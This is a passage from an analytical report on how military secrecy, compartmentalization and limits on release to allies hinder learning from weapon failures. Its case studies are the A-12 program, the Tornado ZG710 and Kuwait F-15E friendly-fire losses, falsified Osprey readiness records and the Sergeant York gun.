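The best-documented dispute over knowledge that may not have crossed between programs concerns the A-12, a Navy attack aircraft that never flew. In 1984 the deputy secretary of defense told the Navy to replace the A-6 Intruder, a carrier-based attack aircraft. The A-12 program, which was to produce the replacement, was a special access program from the start, according to an audit posted by The Black Vault, an online archive of declassified documents. McDonnell Douglas and General Dynamics competed against a team of Northrop, Grumman and Vought, and won the development contract in January 1988. The contract had a fixed price of $4.8 billion, according to *Supreme Court Decides General Dynamics Corp. v. United States* (2011), by the law firm Faegre Drinker.

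Neither winner had built any of the Pentagon's first stealth aircraft. Lockheed had built the F-117, while Northrop had built an experimental surveillance aircraft and had been working on the B-2 bomber since 1981 (Westwick, 2021, *Lessons from Stealth for Emerging Technologies*).

According to FAS's *A-12 Avenger II*, radar could detect the Navy's existing aircraft from about 50 miles away, but was not supposed to detect the A-12 until it was about 10 miles away. An aircraft's radar cross-section measures how strongly it reflects radar, and the cross-section varies with the fourth power of the detection range. To cut the range to a fifth, the designers had to cut the cross-section by a factor of 5 × 5 × 5 × 5, or 625.

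The A-12 grew to more than 30 tons, 30 percent over its design weight and close to the limit for a carrier. Its builders had expected to save weight by using composites, materials that combine fibers with a binder such as resin. The composites did not save the expected weight, and some parts had to be made of heavier metal. The radar and electronics also had problems.

In April 1990 Defense Secretary Dick Cheney testified about a review that had reduced the planned purchase of the A-12 but kept the program. The contractors disclosed only afterward that the first flight would slip and that they could not absorb the extra cost, which FAS puts at $2 billion. Cheney canceled the program on January 7, 1991. By then the two companies had received about $2.7 billion and delivered no aircraft.

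### A defense that no court could try

The Navy terminated the contract "for default," meaning the contractors had failed to do what they promised. If it had ended the contract "for convenience," the government would normally have paid their allowable costs. Instead, the Navy demanded about $1.35 billion back, while the contractors wanted to keep that money and claimed well over $1 billion more, according to 19FortyFive's *The U.S. Navy's 'Flying Dorito' A-12 Avenger II Jet Didn't Just Fail*.

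The contractors relied on a defense called superior knowledge, which ran roughly as follows:

1. The government already had important knowledge about building stealth aircraft.
2. The contractors did not have it and were counting on the government to provide it.
3. The government failed to share it, and they fell behind schedule as a result.
4. So they were not in default.

The second premise appears in *High Court Hears Oral Argument in State Secrets Privilege Case* (Donohue, 2011), and the third in *State Secrets and Today's Supreme Court Decision in General Dynamics Corp* (Chesney, 2011). If all three premises were true, the A-12 would be a strong example for the blockage claim, because the Pentagon would have kept one of its programs from using what it had learned in others.

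To test the premises, a court would have had to examine what the government knew about stealth. The government invoked the state secrets privilege, which lets it withhold evidence whose disclosure would endanger national security. The trial court accepted that the contractors had enough unprivileged evidence for a prima facie case, one that would succeed if unrebutted. But it concluded that too many of the relevant facts were secret for it to decide the issue.

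A judge ruled in 1995 that the Navy should have terminated the contract for convenience, and the court later awarded the contractors $1.2 billion. An appeals court overturned the award in 1999, and the trial judge ruled for the government in 2001.

In *General Dynamics Corp. v. United States* (2011), the U.S. Supreme Court unanimously held that when secrecy makes an apparently valid defense impossible to try, a court should leave the parties where they were on the day they filed suit. The Court reasoned, in a passage quoted in Fed Circuit Blog's *General Dynamics Corp. v. United States*, that both sides "must have assumed the risk" that state secrets would prevent a court from judging the contractors' performance. The Navy therefore could not recover its $1.35 billion, and the contractors could not collect anything more. The dispute ended in 2014, when General Dynamics and Boeing, which had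 absorbed McDonnell Douglas, settled by giving the Navy about $400 million in aircraft and services.

Secrecy kept the courts from determining whether the government had withheld knowledge that could have saved the A-12. It may also have kept the contractors from learning.

### Why the A-12 failed

The contractors had more than a billion dollars riding on their explanation, and there are several others.

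Weight growth is the most obvious explanation, but it doesn't explain why the aircraft was so heavy. Inexperience with composites is a better one, and it fits the contractors' story if other stealth programs had already solved the same problems. Even then, documents might not have been enough. Westwick stresses how much of stealth was shop-floor skill, since workers had to cut and shape materials that behaved differently as temperature and humidity changed. Kelly Johnson, who founded Skunk Works, said the Soviets could not have copied his SR-71 spy plane even with the blueprints, because they couldn't work titanium well enough. Workers from the different programs would probably have had to meet to pass on that kind of skill, and separate access lists make such meetings difficult.

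Commercial rivalry might have prevented sharing anyway, since Northrop had just lost the A-12 contract and had little commercial reason to teach the winners. But rivalry had not always prevented it. Collier recounts that the Air Force made Northrop's early work on how an aircraft's edges scatter radar available to Lockheed, Northrop's main competitor in stealth. That work was unclassified, and Northrop had no proprietary claim to it. The Pentagon imposed much tighter secrecy on stealth from 1977.

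The best-documented explanation is that managers ignored warnings. A 1990 inquiry for the Secretary of the Navy found that the contractors' own cost reports pointed to an overrun of about $1 billion. Navy and company program managers relied instead on optimistic recovery plans and disregarded the financial analysts who had raised the problem. This fits the neglect claim and helps explain why the trouble went on so long and surprised Cheney, but it doesn't explain why the aircraft was too heavy.

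Secrecy may have made the warnings easier to ignore. Westwick credits secrecy with protecting Skunk Works from auditors and procurement officers, which helped the company build its first stealth prototype in 20 months. The A-12's managers may have had some of the same protection, but more auditors would have been useful on that program.

The A-12 is therefore good evidence of neglect, while blockage is plausible but untested. The case also involves lost engineering knowledge rather than an automation failure in a fielded weapon, since no crew ever relied on the A-12's software. At most, it suggests how an engineer working on one secret radar could repeat a mistake that engineers on another had already corrected.

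### Five programs with the same faulty part

A simple model shows the harm isolation could cause. Suppose five programs use the same faulty component, which fails at random about once every 100 months in each program. Each program repairs its own component after it first fails.

If the five programs share what they learn, the other four can make the repair after the first failure, before their own components fail. Five components fail five times as often as one, so the expected wait for the first failure is 100 ÷ 5, or 20 months.

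If the programs are isolated, each learns only from its own failure. After the first failure, four faulty components remain, and the expected wait for the next failure is 100 ÷ 4, or 25 months. The waits grow longer as fewer remain.

| Failure | Expected wait since the previous one | Expected time from the start |
|---|---|---|
| First | 20 months | 20 months |
| Second | 25 months | 45 months |
| Third | 33 months | 78 months |
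| Fourth | 50 months | 128 months |
| Fifth | 100 months | 228 months |

Isolation therefore raises the number of failures from one to five, with the last expected 19 years after the start. Many programs won't run that long. Over ten years, each isolated program has a 70 percent chance of a failure, so the expected total is about 3.5, compared with about one if the programs share lessons.

This comparison overstates the benefit of sharing because it assumes that everyone who hears about the fault fixes it immediately, which militaries often fail to do. The Osprey's unresolved risks had a median age of about nine years, and F-35 lessons spread poorly even between services that were free to share them. The next table uses the same five programs but changes what the other four do after the first failure.

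| What the other four programs do | Expected failures in all |
|---|---|
| Repair the part at once | 1 |
| Repair it after two years | 1.9 |
| Half repair it at once, half ignore the warning | 3 |
| Repair it after nine years | 3.6 |
| Never hear about it | 5 |

The figure for two years comes from the chance that a component fails while waiting for repair, which is 1 − e^(−24/100), or about 21 percent. Across four programs, this adds about 0.9 failures to the first one.

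Removing the compartments would prevent four failures out of five in a military that acts at once, but only 1.4 in one that takes nine years to act. Secrecy does the most damage in a military that is otherwise good at learning, which is one reason the neglect and blockage claims are hard to separate.

The model also assumes that the programs know they use the same part. The manufacturer may be the only organization that gets failed parts back from all five. But under the 2024 instruction, industry representatives get access only to the special access information covered by their contracts. The engineer who examines one program's failed part may not know where the others went or under what conditions they failed.

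### What compartments protect

The argument for compartments is that they limit the damage any one spy, thief or careless employee can do. Someone with access to a single program can't give away the others. The threat to stealth was real, because the Soviet Union had a vigorous program to penetrate American aerospace companies, including the stealth contractors.

Failure reports are especially sensitive, but other information can also reveal a weapon's secrets. The Pentagon kept the B-2's shape secret for years because even its outline could have given clues about how to detect it.

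The history of stealth aircraft shows what a country can lose by publishing research. Pyotr Ufimtsev, a physicist at a Soviet military radar institute, openly published a theory in Russian of how objects scatter radar waves. The US Air Force had it translated, and Northrop's engineers recognized it as a breakthrough. Keeping the theory secret might have delayed American stealth, but it would not have given the Soviet Union a stealth aircraft of its own, because the Soviet military had shown no interest in using the theory for aircraft.

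Compartments also cause problems within a single program. Westwick attributes much of the success of stealth to close contact between designers and production workers, but on the B-2, classification put a barrier between the design offices and the shop floor. Security also added perhaps 15 percent to the bomber's cost. The secrecy did not work completely, since the Soviets had learned of the stealth effort by 1975, partly by reading the American trade press.

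Whether a finding should cross between programs depends on the risk of repeated failures and the risk of a leak. In the five-program example, if half of the warned programs act, sharing prevents two failures. If a leak would do as much harm as 100 failures, sharing is worthwhile only if it raises the chance of a leak by less than two percentage points. These figures are invented, but they show why the same rule against sharing could be sensible for a secret radar frequency and wasteful for a cracked hose.

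### Ways to get a warning across

One remedy is to rely on reviewers cleared for several programs. In stealth development, this helped pass on a good idea, though not a lesson from a failure. The Air Force and DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, kept the Lockheed and Northrop teams strictly apart. While the companies competed to build a surveillance aircraft, Lockheed considered a flying wing, a design with no separate fuselage. DARPA's managers gave the work to Northrop but hinted that it should consider a flying wing. Northrop chose another layout for that aircraft, then used a flying wing for the B-2.

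A few managers who could see both programs used their discretion to pass the hint from one to the other. They could pass on a warning about a fault in the same way, but only if a reviewer noticed the connection. A company that expects its ideas to reach a competitor may also tell the reviewer less.

A second remedy is a sanitized alert, a warning that omits anything identifying the program. For example, a program could warn that a certain circuit board fails below −20°C and that users should heat or replace it, without naming the weapon or its mission. The 2024 instruction already requires something similar for another purpose. Each program must draft a description of its expected military effect that people outside the program can read, or write "not releasable at this level" if it can't. The instruction describes no standing system for fault alerts.

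Even a sanitized alert about the circuit board may reveal that two programs exist if they are the only ones that use it. Sanitizing can also leave a warning so vague that engineers need to ask whether it applies to them. An intermediary with access to both programs could carry their questions back, much as the Air Force's gatekeepers contact people who report errors and keep those people's names confidential.

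Another approach is to put less information under special access. The 2024 policy for space programs requires a technical reason for special access, which could let cleared engineers see findings without joining a separate list. The instruction has a similar check for all programs. Officials must consider whether ordinary classification would protect some or all of a secret capability before regional commands can plan with it. Both measures could help failure reports circulate, but neither requires anyone to send them.

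Congress has concentrated on the computer networks. In May 2026 a House subcommittee proposed section 1521 of the annual defense bill, published in the House Armed Services Committee's *H.R. 8800—National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027*. It would give the Pentagon 180 days to produce a plan for modernizing its Top Secret and special access networks. The plan would have to identify the networks' technical limits, improve data sharing between them and estimate the computing power they need for uses such as artificial intelligence. The Pentagon would report its progress to the defense committees every year for the next five years. The plan and reports would be classified but could include an unclassified summary.

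Better networks could carry an alert from one program to another in minutes, but section 1521 would not change who may read the alert. The section also doesn't mention failure reports. Section 1501 covers the reporting of AI failures.

By June the network plan had become section 1541 of the defense bill, according to *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33*, Texas congressman Gooden's proposal to rewrite it. The House passed the bill 216 to 212 on July 22, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FY2027 NDAA*, which listed it as not yet enacted.

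## What allies are told about failures

Unlike a special access list, which keeps out individuals, a limit on release to allies keeps out whole countries. Suppose Poland has a Patriot battery next to the American one in the invented case. Even if the American crew gets the Secret report on the loose tracking rule, the Polish crew can't read it until an American official approves its release, whatever clearances Poland has given them.

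During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, four coalition nations fielded 22 of the Patriot fire units, according to the Defense Science Board, a Pentagon advisory panel. A fault in the American software could therefore affect those nations' armed forces and any ally whose pilots flew within range.

### How a finding reaches an ally

A classified finding would reach the Polish crew roughly like this:

1. Poland asks for it, or an American who works with the Poles proposes sharing it.
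2. The request goes to the service that produced the report. For secrets that the Army originated, the U.S. Army's *AR 380-10* gives disclosure authority to the Chief of Staff, the Vice Chief of Staff and the Under Secretary. Specialists called foreign disclosure officers handle most requests on behalf of such officials.
3. The disclosure officer checks Poland's ceiling, the highest level of classification that national policy lets it receive for that kind of information. Anything above the ceiling needs an exception.
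4. The officer checks that Poland has promised to protect what it receives. The usual instrument is a general security agreement, a treaty-like deal that sets out each side's duties, as a handbook posted by the Federation of American Scientists explains.
5. Someone edits and marks the report. "NOFORN" means that no foreign national may see it, and "REL TO" followed by a list of countries means that those countries may.

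Declassifying information doesn't remove the need for approval to share it with allies. The Marine Corps Association's *Foreign Disclosure* warns Marines that sharing even controlled unclassified information, which is sensitive but not secret, violates national policy unless someone has approved it. An American sergeant who casually tells the Polish crew about the false alarm may therefore be breaking the rules.

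Posting a Polish officer inside an American headquarters doesn't help much either. Under the Department of Defense's *DoDD 5230.20* (2005), foreign officers posted there could see only what their own governments were allowed to receive, and officials could not grant exceptions just to make a posting work.

The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *CJCSM 3150.25B* (2018), the manual for the American lessons-learned program, included an annex on disclosing lessons to partner nations. The 2023 edition has no such annex. The 2018 manual also covered information from allies, which needs the same protection as American information of equal classification. Users were supposed to consult a security manager before putting any of it in the joint database. These rules could delay a Polish report on a Patriot false alarm on its way to American crews.

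### Why failures are harder to release than successes

A government that wants to sell a missile system will readily tell customers its range, which may also deter enemies. Sharing a report that the software mistakes jets descending at a certain angle for missiles is much more dangerous, because an enemy who obtained it could send drones in at that angle to make the battery waste its missiles.

American disclosure policy widens this difference because it requires each release to bring the United States a benefit at least equal to the value of the information. That benefit is easy to identify when a performance figure helps close a sale. It is harder to identify for a failure report, which might only prevent an accident that would never have happened anyway, or one that would have happened to somebody else.

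Sales also give the seller a motive to keep quiet, since a customer who learns of a fault may demand a free repair or buy from a competitor. It is plausible that sellers act on this motive, but proving it would take a record of an official refusing to share information for that reason. But the seller has a reason to disclose faults too, because the customer's missiles could hit the seller's own aircraft.

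An ally can sometimes receive a fix without being told what failed. New Lines Magazine's *A ‘Friendly Fire’ Incident in Kuwait Points to the Peril of AI* (2026) quotes a retired service member who said that Americans accompany exported Patriots to oversee training, maintenance and operations. Those Americans could install corrected software without explaining what it corrects. The Polish crew would then be protected from this particular false alarm, but would not learn to doubt the system's next label.

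### The loss of Tornado ZG710

On the night of March 22, 2003, an American Patriot battery shot down ZG710, a Royal Air Force Tornado returning to Kuwait from a mission over Iraq. The battery had mistaken it for an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars. Both crew members died.

Britain ran its own inquiry and published a six-page summary, the Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004). The board blamed Patriot's broad criteria for recognizing anti-radiation missiles, along with its firing rules and crew training. The board also made findings about the aircraft, the route and the battery's equipment.

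The Tornado's IFF had passed a ground check before the engines started, and a British air defense unit that regularly tested departing aircraft reported no fault. But the board found no firm evidence that ZG710 answered any query during the mission. It concluded that the IFF had failed, most likely because it lost power, and that some power failures might not trigger a cockpit warning. Crews had a procedure for flying home with a broken IFF, but they could use it only if they knew the IFF was broken.

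ZG710 followed the published procedures for height and speed on its return. The board thought the aircraft might have taken a different route if the people who wrote those procedures had considered the Patriots' positions and range.

The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew talked to their headquarters by radio through a neighboring battery and could not see the wider air picture. They also had not loaded the codes for Mode 1, an unencrypted form of IFF that all coalition aircraft were using. The board suspected that the poor communications had made the codes harder to get.

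#### What the Americans shared and what Britain changed

British and American investigators worked in parallel and shared information openly. The British board received witness statements from American as well as British personnel, and said it could not have built such an accurate picture without the US Army's help. American rules forbid sharing statements that witnesses give a safety board in confidence, so the American statements presumably came from another source, such as the legal investigation.

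Britain then worked on the parts it controlled. The head of RAF Strike Command recommended testing every aircraft's IFF after takeoff to catch faults that developed after the ground check. He also wanted the Tornado's cockpit warning to work in every kind of IFF failure. In May 2004 the ministry said it was carrying out the recommendations. According to a news story reposted by the AI Incident Database, a public catalog of harm involving automated systems, steps were under way to give all Tornados a new IFF system.

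The British board thought Patriot's criteria should have been much tighter, but only the Americans could tighten them. It sensibly recommended sending its full report to the two American boards and having British liaison officers at CENTCOM follow up on what the United States did, which was about as far as an ally could go.

Defense minister Caplin (2004) placed the summary in the House of Commons library, where anyone could learn that Patriot's criteria were too wide. An Australian Army website later used the accident to teach soldiers that automatic systems work within the limits people give them. McCarthy (2013), in *A System Theoretic Safety Analysis of Friendly Fire Prevention*, a thesis at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, used the British findings to reanalyze the accident. Neither the website nor the thesis needed a disclosure officer to release the information. Publication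 by one ally can therefore partly replace release to all the others, but it also informs enemies.

Secrecy and the families' wishes both limited what became public. In its notice of the deaths, *Flight Lieutenant Kevin Barry Main and Flight Lieutenant David Rhys Williams killed* (2003), the ministry says that both families asked it to release no further details.

### Four inquiries compared

The loss of ZG710 was one of four fatal friendly fire incidents that Britain investigated after the invasion. *Select Committee on Public Accounts Twenty-First Report* (2007), by the members of Parliament who scrutinize government spending, lists how long each inquiry took and why. The ministry's target was 14 weeks.

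| Incident, March 2003 | Time to finish the inquiry | Further time to publish | Main reasons for the delays |
|---|---|---|---|
| American Patriot shoots down an RAF Tornado | 12 months | 2 months | A study of the Tornado's IFF; American data in an incompatible format; notifying relatives |
| British tank fires on another British tank | 28 months | 4 months | A police investigation; new evidence; a special facility for testing amid uranium dust |
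| American A-10 aircraft attacks a British vehicle | 14 months | 20 months | Waiting for the American report, then for its declassification |
| Royal Marines landing craft comes under fire | 8 months | 26 months | Police investigations; the Royal Navy did not know it had to publish |

American secrecy caused a long delay in one of the four cases. The slowest inquiry involved only British forces, and the slowest publication was late because the Royal Navy did not know about a rule. In the Tornado case, the problem with the American data was its file format.

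The A-10 case shows most clearly that the secrecy kept families and Parliament waiting much more than it kept British investigators from learning. The British board waited for the American report, which became available in December 2003, and finished its own work in 2004. Britain then spent many months trying to persuade the United States to declassify the report, and a heavily redacted version came out in September 2005. The case supports the scrutiny claim, at least for an ally as close as Britain.

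The committee also describes how supply problems, rather than secrecy, kept a lesson from reaching troops. For the 2003 war, the ministry printed 60,000 cards to help troops tell friend from enemy and shipped them to the region, but could not hand them out.

Britain had advantages that most allies lack. Its own airmen had died, which gave it grounds to demand answers, and it had the aircraft's data recorder and its own officers in the coalition's headquarters. A country that operated Patriots but had lost nobody had none of these. The public record of ZG710 doesn't show what the United States told the four nations with their own fire units, or how soon. Those four are the real test of whether limits on release stop learning, and the British case, though better documented, can't substitute for them.

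### The F-15Es lost over Kuwait

On the morning of March 2, 2026, Kuwaiti forces mistakenly shot down three American F-15E fighters over Kuwait. Some accounts give the date as March 1 because it was still March 1 in Washington. All six crew members ejected safely. Kuwait acknowledged the incident, and CENTCOM said it happened during an attack by Iranian aircraft, missiles and drones.

It is less certain what fired. CENTCOM attributed the losses to "Kuwaiti air defenses," which could mean fighters or ground-based missiles. The Aviationist's *Kuwaiti F/A-18 Allegedly Involved in F-15E Friendly Fire Incident* (2026) recounts a later Wall Street Journal report that cited three people familiar with initial reports. One US official told the newspaper that a single Kuwaiti F/A-18 pilot had fired three missiles. CENTCOM declined to comment because the investigation was still open.

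By May, Air Force Times' *Congressional report tallies 42 US aircraft lost or damaged* (2026) presented the fighter story as fact. On June 17, Iranian state television broadcast an interview with three masked pilots, who claimed that their low-level raid on an American base in Kuwait had confused the Kuwaitis into firing. The pilots had an obvious interest in taking the credit. The defense journalist Binnie (2026), in *Iran conflict 2026*, still called the story uncorroborated after the broadcast.

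Videos of the incident favor the fighter account. Newdick (2026), in *Kuwaiti F/A-18’s Triple Friendly Fire Shootdown Gets Stranger By The Day*, examined one that appears to show an F/A-18 close to a burning F-15E. Nobody had confirmed that the video was authentic, though Newdick saw every sign that it was. He thought the weapon was probably a short-range, heat-seeking missile. The F-15E has no sensor to warn of such missiles, which would explain why one of the jets was flying straight and level when it was hit.

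Investigators do not appear to have released a cause by early December 2026. In a version updated after early September, the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Aircraft Combat Losses in Operation Epic Fury* (2026) still cited only CENTCOM's March statement for the three jets. *U.S. military explains cause of F16 crash over the Middle East* (Toropin, 2026), an Associated Press story from December 6, still referred to Kuwaiti air defenses.

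#### Whether automation had anything to do with it

Three days after the shootdown, New Lines Magazine treated it as a warning about AI in weapons. It said the general consensus pointed to a Patriot, and that the cause might be software, human error or both. There may not have been a consensus, and suspicion soon shifted to the fighter.

If an F/A-18 did fire at close range, a person probably made the final decision to fire each of the three missiles. A former F/A-18 pilot told Newdick that the radar locks on to a target and cues the missile almost by itself, but the pilot has to pull the trigger. The former pilot could imagine one accidental launch, but not three. He could also just about imagine a ground controller directing the pilot to the wrong aircraft, so that the pilot "has seen what he wanted to see."

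The identification friend or foe (IFF) equipment that both types of aircraft carry may have played a part. The Aviationist suggested wrong codes or a malfunction as possible causes, but added that a missing reply would not by itself justify firing, since Western air forces normally require pilots to identify such an aircraft by eye. Pilots can also get visual identification wrong, as in 1994, when two American F-15 pilots mistook two US Army Black Hawk helicopters over Iraq for enemies and shot them down, killing 26 people.

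Until investigators explain the misidentification, nobody can say whether this was an automation failure in the sense used here.

The case does show that allies have to release information to each other. In 2003 the United States had the battery's records and Britain had the aircraft's. In 2026 Kuwait probably has much of the evidence about why its forces fired, including any cockpit recordings and the pilot's account. If the fault lay in Kuwaiti procedures, Kuwait would have to decide how much to tell the Americans.

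### Finding the fault together

Allies can avoid much of the trouble over releasing information about a failure by discovering it together. In the Bold Quest exercises, which the US Joint Staff organizes, aircraft and air defense units from several countries test whether they can recognize one another, including with Mode 5 IFF. If a Polish radar gets no valid answer from an American jet, the Poles have their own record of the problem and don't need an American report to learn of it.

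Exercises mostly find the faults their organizers set out to test for. Bold Quest could show that a radar and a transponder are incompatible. It would be less likely to reproduce a battery sent to war without its communications equipment, or a power failure that also disables the warning light.

NATO has a permanent body for sharing lessons, the Joint Analysis and Lessons Learned Centre in Lisbon. It studies exercises and operations, publishes the alliance's lessons handbook and runs an online portal for lessons from members, so countries don't have to arrange every exchange separately. But each country decides which of its secrets to contribute, so a Patriot finding marked NOFORN would never reach the portal. Under the 2018 lessons-learned manual, American users also needed a NATO security briefing and a confirmed need to know before they could open the alliance's classified information.

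These arrangements are some evidence that allies can learn from each other's secret failures. They work best for countries that already train together and trust each other with secrets, and for faults that show up in peacetime. Kuwait is not a NATO member, so its pilots would depend mainly on what the United States agreed to tell Kuwait directly, even though they share some of the world's most crowded military airspace with American crews.

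## Failures hidden from superiors

Classification, access lists and limits on release control who may read a record. But when subordinates hide a failure, they falsify the record or never make one, so clearance does not help a superior find out about it.

Officials can mislead the public while telling their superiors the truth, so the disputed official statements about the cruiser *Vincennes*, which shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988, do not necessarily count as hiding a failure from superiors. Warnings that managers read and set aside, like the cost warnings on the A-12, do not necessarily count either.

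### The Osprey squadron's maintenance records

In 2000 the Marine Corps had one squadron flying the Osprey, a training unit at New River, North Carolina. Crashes in April and December killed 23 Marines. The Navy had not yet decided whether to begin full-rate production, and the Pentagon's independent test director had cautioned that the aircraft's reliability and availability needed more work, according to a U.S. House hearing record.

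One measure of availability is the mission-capable rate, the share of a squadron's aircraft that are fit for a mission. In the Department of Defense's *DoD News Briefing* (2001), Lieutenant General Fred McCorkle, the head of Marine aviation, compared inflating this rate to a taxi owner saying that 80 percent of his taxis run every day when the true figure is 70. The lie hides how often the taxis break down, though it doesn't put a bad tire on any of them.

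On January 12, 2001, the Navy secretary's office received an anonymous letter and an audiotape. The writer, who claimed to be an Osprey mechanic, said the squadron had been listing aircraft as fully mission capable when they couldn't fly, for more than two years. On the tape, the squadron's commander, Lieutenant Colonel Fred Leberman, told his Marines that they needed to lie because "this program is in jeopardy," according to CBS News' *More Bad News For The Osprey* (2001).

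The Marine Corps' inspector general opened the inquiry, but the Defense Department's inspector general soon took over because the Marine commandant wanted to avoid any appearance of bias, the Associated Press reported in News On 6's *INVESTIGATION finds Osprey commander falsified aircraft records* (2001). Investigators interviewed about 475 people and examined some 3,000 documents. They concluded that the Osprey squadron had falsified maintenance data and readiness records from December 20, 2000, to January 11, 2001, according to the Department of Defense Inspector General's *Semiannual Report to the Congress* (2001). The falsification lasted three weeks rather than two years, and it did not contribute to either crash because it began after both.

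The inspector general attributed the falsification to pressure Leberman perceived from his superiors, who he believed wanted better readiness numbers to improve the chances of a favorable production decision. Investigators found no evidence that anyone above him had ordered or suggested the falsification. When a reporter asked McCorkle whether the commander had been under pressure to show better rates, he said no, and added that many people "perceive pressure on the highway of life." Both accounts could be true, because a commander who knows that his program depends on a number can feel pressure to improve it without being ordered to.

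Leberman and his immediate superior, Colonel James Schleining, received letters of reprimand. A hearing found Schleining derelict because he should have known about the false reports, according to the Southeast Missourian's *Osprey investigation finds three liable*. The hearing also found against an assistant maintenance officer who knew about them, but cleared the general in charge of the air wing, according to the newspaper's *Three Marine officers found liable in Osprey investigation*.

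Classification did not cause any of this. In November, before the falsification began, Brigadier General James Amos had told Pentagon reporters that Osprey readiness had risen from 57 to 73 percent. The figures were open enough to share with the press, and Schleining was entitled to examine the data behind them.

### False reports in the Army

Leberman was protecting an aircraft program that might not survive, which is an unusual position for a commander. In *Lying to Ourselves*, Wong and Gerras (2015), retired Army officers who worked at the Army War College, argue that false reports are routine in the US Army under ordinary pressure. They cite a 2002 study that counted 297 days of mandatory training that company commanders had to fit into 256 available days. A company that trained on every available day could complete only about 86 percent of the requirements, but its commander could seldom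 report less than full compliance.

Wong and Gerras talked with scores of officers, from captains to colonels, at four Army posts and the Pentagon. Many at first denied ever sending a false report. After about 20 minutes, they usually began to hint that they had, and then admitted it more freely. One captain said that a squad would choose its smartest member to take an online course nine times, so that all nine soldiers got a certificate. Another had reported for months that 90 percent of his vehicles were ready, knowing that they would break down if anyone told him to move them.

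Some of the false reporting happened in combat zones. Units in Iraq and Afghanistan had to prepare a slide presentation on every contact with the enemy, and a senior officer said that people left contacts unreported to avoid the work. A captain admitted that after a couple of months he was copying old slides whenever a new incident looked similar. If a Patriot crew did the same with false alarms, engineers would lose the small differences that might reveal the cause.

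Superiors had some idea that reports were false. Army staff officers in the Pentagon said they didn't trust the compliance data, and one had submitted inaccurate data himself before he moved there. But a general can know that some reports are false without knowing which ones.

Officers told Wong and Gerras that they reported accurately when it mattered, for example when they needed to evacuate casualties. But they disagreed about what mattered. Some thought it acceptable to keep quiet about an accidental shot if it was a simple mistake that was easy to deal with, while others considered it a serious breach of discipline. A canceled missile launch that hurt nobody could easily divide officers in the same way.

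The study doesn't count how many officers admitted to each practice, so it can't show how common false reports are. In group discussions, one confession encourages another, and perhaps some exaggeration, but an officer is unlikely to tell a roomful of colleagues about something that could end his career. The interviewers pressed people who gave vague answers, which may have drawn out the truth or just what the interviewers expected to hear. The examples concern training, vehicles and paperwork, not faulty weapon software.

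Audits that compare reports with records are better evidence of how often units hide failures. The Naval Audit Service found in August 2001 that 9 of the 15 Marine aviation squadrons it checked had overstated their readiness, though an overstatement may be a mistake rather than deliberate.

### The Sergeant York gun

The Sergeant York was an Army antiaircraft weapon whose computer used radar to direct its twin 40-millimeter guns. The Army planned to buy 614 of them for about $4 billion. Official reviews of the program describe omissions and misplaced optimism, which can leave senior officials as badly informed as a forged record would.

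The Army wanted the Sergeant York gun quickly, so it let two companies compete for 29 months with very little government supervision. It also restricted access to the companies and their information, to protect commercial secrets and make a protest from the loser less likely. Only a few officials followed the early work. According to GAO's *Sergeant York* (1986), this left senior Army leaders, the defense secretary's office and Congress little chance to examine the program critically and contributed to unwarranted optimism. Charles Bernard, the Pentagon's director of land warfare programs, told Stars and Stripes (1985) that without such an extreme hands-off approach "we could have learned a lot earlier about problems." He had favored a missile instead of the gun, so he was not a neutral witness.

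The information Congress received was incomplete. To test the gun's durability, the Army had planned to fire 15,000 rounds and drive it 4,000 miles. It fired about 3,600 rounds and, because parts kept failing, drove less than 300 miles. GAO's Connor (1984) testified that the data sheet for Congress noted only that there had been fewer test events than planned. This was true, but it left out the repeated breakdowns.

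Other automated weapons had similar data sheets. GAO's *Production Of Some Major Weapon Systems Began With Only Limited Operational Test* (1985) describes one that listed cruise missile launches as a partial success even though the missiles had crashed. The sheet for the Aegis cruiser left out a finding that the ship's computer programs needed improvement. GAO thought vague instructions to the people who prepared the sheets might be one reason, so these omissions may not have been deliberate.

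According to Defense Media Network, Congressman Dennis Smith went further and accused the Army of faking some Sergeant York tests, including ones in which target drones carried radar reflectors. His accusation is much weaker evidence than GAO's comparison of the test results with what Congress was told.

### How secrecy can help people hide a failure

Classification reduces the number of people who can contradict a report, as did the restrictions that protected commercial information about the Sergeant York. Suppose that each person who knows a report is false has a 10 percent chance of telling someone in authority. The chance that at least one person will speak up is 65 percent if ten people know, but 19 percent if only two do.

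The calculation assumes that people decide independently, which is unrealistic in a military unit. Several officers in the Osprey squadron knew about the false records and, the inspector general found, did nothing to stop them. They all served under the man who had asked for the false records, so one officer's silence probably made it easier for the next to stay silent.

Secrecy also limits whom a dissenter can tell. The Osprey letter could go to an administrative office without anyone breaking a secrecy rule. A mechanic on a special access program would first have to find an inspector on the program's access list, and might have to identify himself to do so.

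### What people gain by hiding it

Promotion is the most personal motive for hiding failures. One officer told Wong and Gerras that a company commander who truthfully reported 85 percent completion would look like a failure, because every other commander had reported 100. A superior who can't check the reports will rank the honest commander last, and cuts in the size of the Army made such comparisons more threatening.

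Money also gives program managers a motive to hide failures. The Sergeant York contract let the Army buy guns at fixed prices on set dates, regardless of their technical performance. The first two orders had target prices of $350 million and $439 million. GAO said the favorable prices put pressure on officials to keep to the schedule despite the gun's problems, and bad news would have made the schedule harder to justify.

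A squadron reports the readiness scores that superiors use to judge its commander and, for a new aircraft, the whole program, so it can have all of these motives to hide failures at once. Patriot crews would be similarly tempted to hide false alarms if the Army used the count to rate them or to decide whether to buy more batteries.

### Automatic logs

Automatic recordings help investigators when pilots forget or misremember, and can also expose a lie. The Osprey that crashed in December 2000 carried a protected flight recorder and equipment that recorded vibration and engine data. Investigators used such data to reconstruct the last half minute of the flight, which ended after a hydraulic failure and a software error.

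The same recorders would probably not have exposed the false readiness figures. The Marine Corps had grounded its Ospreys after the crash, so during the three weeks of falsification a healthy aircraft and a broken one would both have logged no flights. To tell them apart, an inspector would have needed a record of each aircraft's condition, such as automatic results from ground tests.

A figure calculated from records can also be wrong because the records are wrong. In *MV-22 Squadrons Could Improve Reporting of Mission Capability Rates and Readiness* (2013), the inspector general found that five of six Osprey squadrons had calculated their mission capability rates from erroneous inventory reports and work orders. If a mechanic closes a work order before finishing the repair, the rate will be wrong even if the arithmetic is correct.

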